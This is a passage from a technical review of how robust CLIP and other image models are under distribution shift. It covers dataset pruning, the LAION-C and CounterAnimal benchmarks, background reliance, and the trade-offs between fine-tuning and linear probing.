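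$$s(x,t)>\max_{z\in \text{ImageNet}} s(z,t)$$

where z ranges over ImageNet's training images. Suppose that the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch then has to go. After doing this for each test image, they added ImageNet's own training images with template captions. The nearest training image to any test image is then exactly as near as it would be for a model trained on ImageNet.

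To save computation, they started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of the collection that trains CLIP almost as well. All the models below are CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, trained on data that includes ImageNet.

| Training data | LAION images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
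| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 44.1% | 22.7% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 23.4% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set by 3.4 points. Pruning for each of the other four test sets removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that set by less than half a point.

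These losses are small compared with CLIP's lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The unpruned CLIP model scores about 36 points higher than that and the pruned one about 31 points higher, so the very similar images account for roughly 15% of the lead. They conclude that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

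### Training on photographs only

The pruned data still contained many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, re-examined it with a classifier that recognises an image's style. At least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six test sets were clearly drawings, paintings or other renditions, compared with 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning. In absolute numbers, roughly three quarters of the clear renditions had survived.

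To build the style classifier, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, labelling images that preserve fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then set the classifier's threshold high enough that 98% of its style assignments on a validation set were correct. About 57 million images classified as natural became LAION-Natural, and about 16 million classified as renditions became LAION-Rendition. The other 64% of LAION-200M could not be classified with enough certainty to use.

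The test sets needed the same cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The cleaned version keeps 15,847 of the 30,000 images. The researchers also cleaned the other ImageNet test sets and those of DomainNet, which shows objects in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles.

The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

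| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions lowers accuracy on renditions by 21.8 points relative to training on a random sample, a loss of more than half. The two mixtures control for the absence of ambiguous images from LAION-Natural. They lack these images too, but models trained on the mixtures are slightly more accurate on renditions than the model trained on the random sample, so the absence of ambiguous images is unlikely to explain the loss.

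The true loss may be a little larger, because the style classifier makes mistakes and some renditions probably remain in LAION-Natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained on smaller sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on an equally large random sample. They expect the same at larger scales, which is reasonable, but they had no larger set of natural images to test this.

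The two studies give different answers because they remove different things. Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog. Pruning by similarity removes LAION's closest matches, which are mostly sketches of similar dogs. It leaves sketches of cats, chairs and bicycles, along with millions of photographs of dogs. A model can learn from the other sketches how a few lines represent an object, and from the photographs what a dog looks like, a possibility the 2023 paper had already raised. Removing the whole style takes away the sketches that could teach the model how lines represent objects.

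The 2023 measurements are therefore still valid, and CLIP does not depend mainly on having seen near-copies of the test images. But its success on sketches is weak evidence that it can handle a style it has never seen. Testing this now requires images unlike those on the web, which newer test sets such as LAION-C are designed to provide.

The 2024 paper goes too far for some shifts when it calls the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on LAION-200M. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. A greater variety of photographs is a plausible explanation, but neither study isolates its effect.

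### Robustness measured with a second reference test

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that measuring effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy alone favours any model that did not train on ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on ImageNet's own test, which raises the accuracy expected of it under distribution shift and makes it look less robust.

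They made a second reference test by holding out images from YFCC-15M and matching their captions to ImageNet classes. Then they compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The CLIP models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was YFCC.

For example, suppose two models both score 45% on the shifted images. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 60% on ImageNet and 30% on YFCC, while model B, trained on YFCC, scores 50% and 40%. B looks more robust if ImageNet is the baseline, because it matches A on the shifted images despite scoring lower on ImageNet, but A looks more robust by the same reasoning if YFCC is the baseline.

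Shi and colleagues propose using both reference accuracies, x and y, to predict shifted accuracy:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

The line from the ordinary definition becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the distance in accuracy above it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_1(f),\mathrm{Acc}_2(f)\big)$$

They fit the plane to models trained on each dataset and on mixtures of the two, then repeated this with 15 million LAION pairs in place of YFCC. The table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, on the four shifts they used (all but ImageNet-A). The OpenCLIP models are public CLIP models they downloaded. They used neither these nor the fine-tuned models to fit the baselines.

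| Models | ImageNet as only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC-15M | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-15M | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP trained on YFCC | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| YFCC models after fine-tuning on ImageNet | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| LAION models after fine-tuning on ImageNet | −1.3 | 2.0 |

The near-zero averages in the first two rows are weak evidence on their own, because those CLIP models helped determine the plane. The OpenCLIP rows are better evidence, and there the average advantage also nearly disappears, although the LAION models keep a 7.5-point advantage on ImageNet-R. The plane also fits much better than a line. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R scores on the logit scale, while the two accuracies together explain 98%.

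This undermines the idea that CLIP's training method makes a model more robust than its data would lead one to expect. Shi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the findings of Fang and colleagues, but the two are easy to reconcile. If the training data determines which shifted images a model can classify, then accuracy on a sample of that data should help predict accuracy on the shifted images. A sample of LAION, for instance, also includes drawings.

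The objection doesn't change CLIP's scores, so CLIP is still a better choice than a ResNet-101 for classifying sketches. It also doesn't affect relative robustness, which is calculated without a baseline.

Claims about how much effective robustness a model loses in fine-tuning depend more on the choice of reference. The models that Shi and colleagues trained look less robust after fine-tuning when ImageNet is the only reference, but with two references, the YFCC models drop by about one point and the LAION models gain two. These figures suggest that part of the usual drop reflects the advantage that fine-tuning gives a model on ImageNet's own test. They don't show that fine-tuning is harmless, because the groups are small and differ in overall accuracy.

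Using two references requires knowing what every model was trained on, which excludes OpenAI's CLIP and most of the strongest newer models. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a test set such as ImageNet-Sketch may hardly count as shifted for a model trained on web data. For these reasons, a single ImageNet reference remains common, and its results are best read as a comparison with ImageNet-trained models.

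### Signs of robustness inside the model

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) kept ImageNet as the reference and looked for differences in what robust and non-robust models compute. They compared 39 models: zero-shot CLIP models trained on web data, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, networks trained only on ImageNet, and the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions. The last group is especially useful because those models learned from text but are not robust.

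When they fed ImageNet test images into the encoders, many of the robust ones produced output vectors in which a few entries were far larger than the rest. They call these entries outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis of the vector h:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(h)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here d is the number of entries, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. Entries drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. If one of 512 entries is ten times the standard deviation of the others, the kurtosis rises to about 16.

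The networks trained only on ImageNet and the models trained on ImageNet-Captions had values near 3. Crabbé and colleagues found clearly higher values only in robust models. They suggest that large and varied training data causes both outlier features and robustness, and they do not claim that the outliers make a model robust.

They checked this on CoCa, another type of image-text model. The last column below shows how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "flower" or "swirly", they could reliably detect along at least one of the directions that the classification head uses.

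| CoCa model | Effective robustness | Kurtosis | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 24 points | 12.0 | 674 |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 14 points | 3.6 | 530 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 34 points | 15.5 | 747 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 21 points | 4.6 | 629 |

High kurtosis is a useful hint that a pretrained model is robust, and one can compute it without any shifted images. Low kurtosis is much less informative, because fine-tuning removes nearly all of the outliers but leaves more than half of the effective robustness. A fine-tuned model can therefore still be far more robust than an ordinary ImageNet network.

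Fine-tuning also reduces the number of concepts a model encodes, but this number is a poor indicator of robustness. Some non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions encode about as many concepts as the robust ones. Learning from text seems to enrich a model's representations without making it more robust, which agrees with what Fang and colleagues found from accuracy alone.

The last sign is a dominant direction in the classification head. Crabbé and colleagues split the head's matrix into directions and measured how strongly each one affects the class scores, given the vectors that the encoder usually produces. In every robust zero-shot CLIP model, one direction affected the scores far more than the average direction did. Fine-tuning weakened this direction without removing it, and often changed what it encodes. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, it best detected the textures "meshed", "perforated"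 and "flecked" before fine-tuning, and "tennis court" afterwards. But the models trained on ImageNet-Captions have such directions too, so their presence alone does not distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

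## Tests built for models trained on web data

ImageNet's photographs are mostly clean, so the corrupted images of ImageNet-C were a fair test of generalisation for models trained on ImageNet. But the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a web-trained model may score well on ImageNet-C because its training data included such corruptions.

To get around this problem, some researchers distort images in ways that are rare even on the web. Others test for mistakes that models can learn from web data, such as relying on the surrounding snow to recognise a polar bear.

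### Six artificial distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C* from 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 285 classes, which they sorted into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. They applied six distortions to each image at five intensities, which gave 131,040 test images.

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
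- Vertical lines redraws the image as short line segments, each in the average colour of the region it replaces.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard divides the image into a 14×14 grid and changes the brightness of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.

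Li and colleagues set the intensities so that at the highest level either people or a medium-sized Vision Transformer could only guess.

LAION-C is a benchmark of image distortions designed to be unlikely to occur even in web-scale data. The paper introducing it gives three arguments that it is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, searching LAION-400M for ImageNet-C's corruptions by name easily turned up similar pictures. Second, scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while the same models still differed widely on LAION-C. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

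These arguments support the comparison, but they do not show that the distortions are absent from web data. Distortions can make a test hard by destroying information, even if they are familiar to the model. The distance compares whole collections, so a few photo mosaics or pieces of glitch art among hundreds of millions of images would barely change it. Even a small share of images can affect accuracy, just as the few drawings in LAION-200M affected CLIP's accuracy on renditions.

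To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on about 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to classify them. Because training on the distortions can raise accuracy this much, Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except to analyse it.

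### Human and machine scores

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. High accuracy earned them a cash bonus. They practiced on images with other distortions so that they could not get used to the ones in the test.

The CLIP models in the table had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores are not zero-shot. EVA-G is a very large model that was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images. The "best human" row shows the best participant's score for each distortion separately.

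| | ImageNet | LAION-C average | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI data) | 88.3% | 57.8% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (LAION-2B) | 88.6% | 57.3% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% |
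| CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on the distortions | – | 87.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 85.4% | 36.4% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 36.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21k) | 85.5% | 47.1% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 81.2% | 19.9% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% |
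| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Best human | – | 55.2% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Average human | – | 47.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% |

The ViT-H/14 scores for shapes and stickers before training on the distortions are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by intensity gives different averages.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. For the CLIP models, this result comes mostly from their scores on two distortions, the luminance checkerboard and the geometric shapes. On the other four distortions, the OpenAI ViT-L/14 averages 48%, about the same as the average participant and nine points below the best participant. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered from a written prompt without fine-tuning for the task, fall between the average and the best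 human overall. Both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current multimodal models perform.

Training on web data does not guarantee an advantage on LAION-C. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, but scores 10.7 points lower on LAION-C. The ViT-B/16 also divides the image into smaller patches, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole gap. Still, zero-shot CLIP's large lead on the natural shifts does not appear here.

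The models also reach their scores differently from people. Li and colleagues measured how often a person and a model were right or wrong on the same images, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two observers made their mistakes independently. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agreed on 66%, κ would be about 0.29. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and the values for people and models stayed below about 0.45.

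Part of the difference may come from the background. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use the background still visible between the stickers. This can help when the object is hidden, but it leads to errors when the object is fully visible and the background is unusual.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test of how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the background of a photograph. Its photographs cover 45 ImageNet animal classes and come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on every photograph. They kept a class if accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between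 backgrounds. For each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the common group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the uncommon group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The gap appears in every CLIP model tested. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for CLIP and ordinary accuracy for the ImageNet networks, in both cases with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers.

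| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
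| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models have smaller gaps, and so do models trained on strictly filtered data such as DataComp-1B. More data of the same kind helps little. Training a ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, roughly five times as much data, reduced the gap only from 20.9 points to 20.0. Wang and colleagues also tested two early multimodal language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, with a shorter list of 20 possible answers. The models' gaps were 8 and 10 points, but they recognised fewer than half the animals even on common backgrounds, so they had less accuracy to lose.

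Surprisingly, the ImageNet networks do better. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on common backgrounds, but the ImageNet network leads by 4.7 points on uncommon ones. Some of this lead comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the photographs. They used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds, which gives CounterAnimal the opposite bias to ImageNet-A, and the gap is largest for that model. They intended this bias because they wanted to expose CLIP's shortcuts. Their results are good evidence that CLIP's robustness is not general, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet training makes a model more robust.

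Training on ImageNet also teaches models shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on ImageNet images that contain a class's typical spurious cues with accuracy on images that lack them. CLIP's effective robustness on this test fell significantly when a linear head trained on ImageNet replaced the zero-shot head. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *From What to How* that zero-shot heads were more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings. Zero-shot heads had other weaknesses, such as errors caused by class names with two meanings or by text in the image.

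Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why CLIP's training does not prevent such shortcuts. They analyse a simplified, linear version of CLIP in which each image has one animal feature and one background feature. Let the animal feature have an average strength of 1 and a variance of $\sigma_a^2$, and let the background feature have strength m and variance $\sigma_b^2$. In a proportion p of the training images, the background fits the class. If p is close to 1 and the background is strong enough, the error rate on animals with the wrong background is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

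$$\kappa_1=\frac{(1+\sigma_a^2)-(2mp-1)}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)^2\sigma_a^2+(2mp-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

The two brackets in the numerator are the trained model's weights on the animal and on the background. With p ≈ 1, m = 2, $\sigma_a$ = 1 and $\sigma_b$ = 0.5, the weights are 2 and 3. Then $\kappa_1$ is −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least about 66% of these animals. Real encoders are not linear and real backgrounds predict the animal less reliably, so the theorem cannot be used to predict the size of CounterAnimal's gap. The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding by Fang and colleagues that the contrastive loss is not what makes CLIP robust.

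### How much of the gap comes from the background

CLIP relies on backgrounds to some extent. The clearest evidence comes from Waterbirds, a test set in which researchers pasted cut-out birds onto backgrounds of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land.

CounterAnimal's photographs are not matched in this way, so its two groups differ in pose as well as scenery. For example, a flamingo in the water is usually standing, while one against the sky is usually flying. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, kept one object, replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the result. If the background caused the whole gap, the gap should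 disappear.

The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. It stayed nearly the same for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp (around 10 points) and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered dataset (around 6 points). Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in the uncommon group may simply be harder, by about 8 to 10 points. They also report that the gap for AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes an outline as an extra input, fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

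The researchers used the correct answer to choose which object to keep, which may be a flaw. It seems to have mattered little, since an automatic choice without the answer gave a gap of 8.8 points instead of 8.5. The enlargement is a more serious complication because it removes differences in the animals' size along with the scenery, so the background may account for less than the 6.5 points that disappeared.

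In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked at individual errors instead. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from the model and records how far the similarity between image and class name drops. This gives a map of the regions that supported the prediction. They count a wrong prediction as background-driven if it rests mainly on regions outside the object.

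CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the common group and 46.6% in the uncommon group, a gap of 14.5 points. The background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, or 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. By this count, the background explains about a tenth of the gap. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

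This method probably underestimates the background's influence. A model's prediction may depend mainly on the spotted cat in an image, while the grass behind it still determines whether the label is jaguar or cheetah. If that label is wrong, Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as a fine-grained confusion, although a different background would have prevented it.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a test in which they control what changes. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, both animals and objects, and used an image-editing model to place the subject of each in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They then made 11 further versions of each edited image, including new viewpoints, smaller objects, flips and rotations, for a total of 396,000 images.

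The table shows zero-shot accuracy for five of the 18 models they tested, and the share of errors that were background-driven.

| Model | New background | New viewpoint as well | Smaller object as well | Background-driven errors: new background | Background-driven errors: smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px (OpenAI) | 57.6% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 28.4% |
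| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 at 512 pixels | 64.9% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 20.3% | 39.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Viewpoint and object size clearly affect accuracy, which supports the claim that CounterAnimal's accuracy gap can have causes other than the background. Models also rely more on the background when the object is smaller, presumably because a smaller object shows less detail.

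But COVAR also gives reason to doubt the low estimate for CounterAnimal. Changing only the background of the original photographs lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. Yet the errors classed as background-driven make up only 15.6% of its 47.8% error rate, or about 7.5 points. Either the editing model also damaged the objects, or the maps miss most of the background's effect. The background's share of the CounterAnimal gap probably lies between a tenth and the larger share that Rubinstein and colleagues found for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and it differs from model to model.

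### Models with secret training data

OpenAI and Google have not published what GPT-4o and Gemini trained on, so outsiders cannot search that data for mosaics or measure its distance from LAION-C. A low score on LAION-C still reveals a weakness, because the fine-tuned CLIP model classified most of the images correctly, which shows that they are recognisable. A high score is evidence of generalisation only if the model had not trained on similar distortions. Models released before LAION-C plausibly had not, but the benchmark's images and code have been public since 2025, so newer models may have. A new distortion that the evaluator keeps private would test those models better.

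CounterAnimal requires only a model's predictions. A large gap shows that the model does worse on photographs with uncommon backgrounds, whatever the reason. A small gap does not show that it ignores backgrounds, because a model trained on other data may have learned other shortcuts. An evaluator could use the model being tested to choose new pairs of backgrounds, but would then have to measure the gap on new photographs, because backgrounds that looked difficult by chance would otherwise exaggerate it.

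COVAR needs only a model's predictions to show which change to an image lowers accuracy. Comparing edited versions with each other is safer than comparing them with the originals, which come from ImageNet and may be in the training data. The maps of important regions require access to the model's internal layers, so outsiders can make them for the published CLIP models but not for GPT-4o or Gemini.

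## Linear probing against full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts

Training a linear probe on ImageNet labels removed most of CLIP's effective robustness, even though the features stayed frozen. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, which could reduce robustness further or produce features that suit the task better on shifted images too.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied when pretrained networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. They measured it after every epoch (one full pass through the training data). Most of the networks were Big Transfer (BiT) models, ResNets that Google had trained to classify large labelled image collections. The largest collection was JFT, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images.

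During fine-tuning on ImageNet, the JFT models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose to a peak partway through and was gone by the end. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R it also peaked and then fell, but some remained. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

After the peak, accuracy on the shifted images kept rising, but more slowly than the baseline. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in effective robustness when they trained only the last layer, so changes in the features can't be the whole cause. They also tried and failed to prevent the loss. In one attempt, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while mixing in ImageNet images. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing, but the network kept no more effective robustness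 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the hardest examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

A similar peak appears in newer models on a different kind of test. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on photographs of birds and tested whether it could match birds of other classes to descriptions that left out the name. When the model was trained on class names alone, its score rose from about 13.9% to a peak of roughly 16 to 18%, but it had lost nearly all of this gain by the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the training classes.

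### Ten shifts and three ways of training

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They also tested LP-FT, which first trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the probe's head. Because probing takes little computation, LP-FT takes about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

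They used six training sets and ten shifted test sets. Living-17, for example, has 17 classes of animals, and a model that learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears is tested on brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 works the same way with 30 broader classes. In FMoW, models are trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

Only half of the shifts involve CLIP. Most of the other base models were trained with MoCo, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same unlabelled image. The table gives accuracy on the shifted images, with the average reference accuracy in the last row.

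| Training data | Shifted test data | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | MoCo ResNet-50 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | Other subtypes | MoCo ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | Other subtypes | MoCo ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
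| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | MoCo ResNet-50 for satellite images | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet | Mean of ImageNetV2, -R, -Sketch and -A | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Average of the ten shifts | | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average reference accuracy | | | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Full fine-tuning was about two points better than probing on the reference data and seven points worse on the shifted data. Probing was more accurate on eight of the ten shifts. Among the ImageNet shifts, the differences were largest on ImageNet-R (70.6% for probing against 52.4% for fine-tuning) and ImageNet-A (45.7% against 27.8%).

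The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the test sets designed to repeat the original collection procedure. On both, the probe did worse mainly because it was a worse classifier overall. Measured against the baselines that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for these test sets, both methods are within 1.5 points of the accuracy expected of an ordinary model, and the probe does slightly better by this measure.

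Without DomainNet, where probing leads by 24 points, its average lead falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. Full fine-tuning also did worse on DomainNet's reference images, which are sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues think this may be due to the small training set of about 20,000 images. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have gone badly on DomainNet as a whole, so this result provides little evidence about a trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy.

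LP-FT had the best average accuracy on both reference and shifted data. Higher reference accuracy does not fully explain its advantage over full fine-tuning. When each method reached 97.2% on the reference test during training on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%. The baseline is the same for both at equal reference accuracy, so LP-FT had 8.4 points more effective robustness.

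### Why fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar and colleagues explain these results with a simplified network that has two linear layers. The first layer is a matrix $B$, which turns an input x into a short list of features. The second is the head v, which turns the features into a single number:

$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$$

The base model supplies $B$, and the head starts at random values or at zero. Linear probing trains only v. Fine-tuning trains both, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Write $e_i$ for the error on example i, the correct output minus the prediction. The gradients, which determine how training changes each layer, are

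$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=-2\sum_i e_i\,v\,x_i^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=-2\sum_i e_i\,Bx_i$$

Every term in the first gradient contains a training input $x_i$. If a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, so that $x_i^{\top}u=0$ for every i, then no update to $B$ changes $Bu$, the features of u. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions in the span of the training inputs.

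The head has no such restriction, because the same v applies to every input. Training fits it to the changed features of the training examples. When a shifted input has a large component along u, the network applies the newly fitted head to old features, and the output is wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion".

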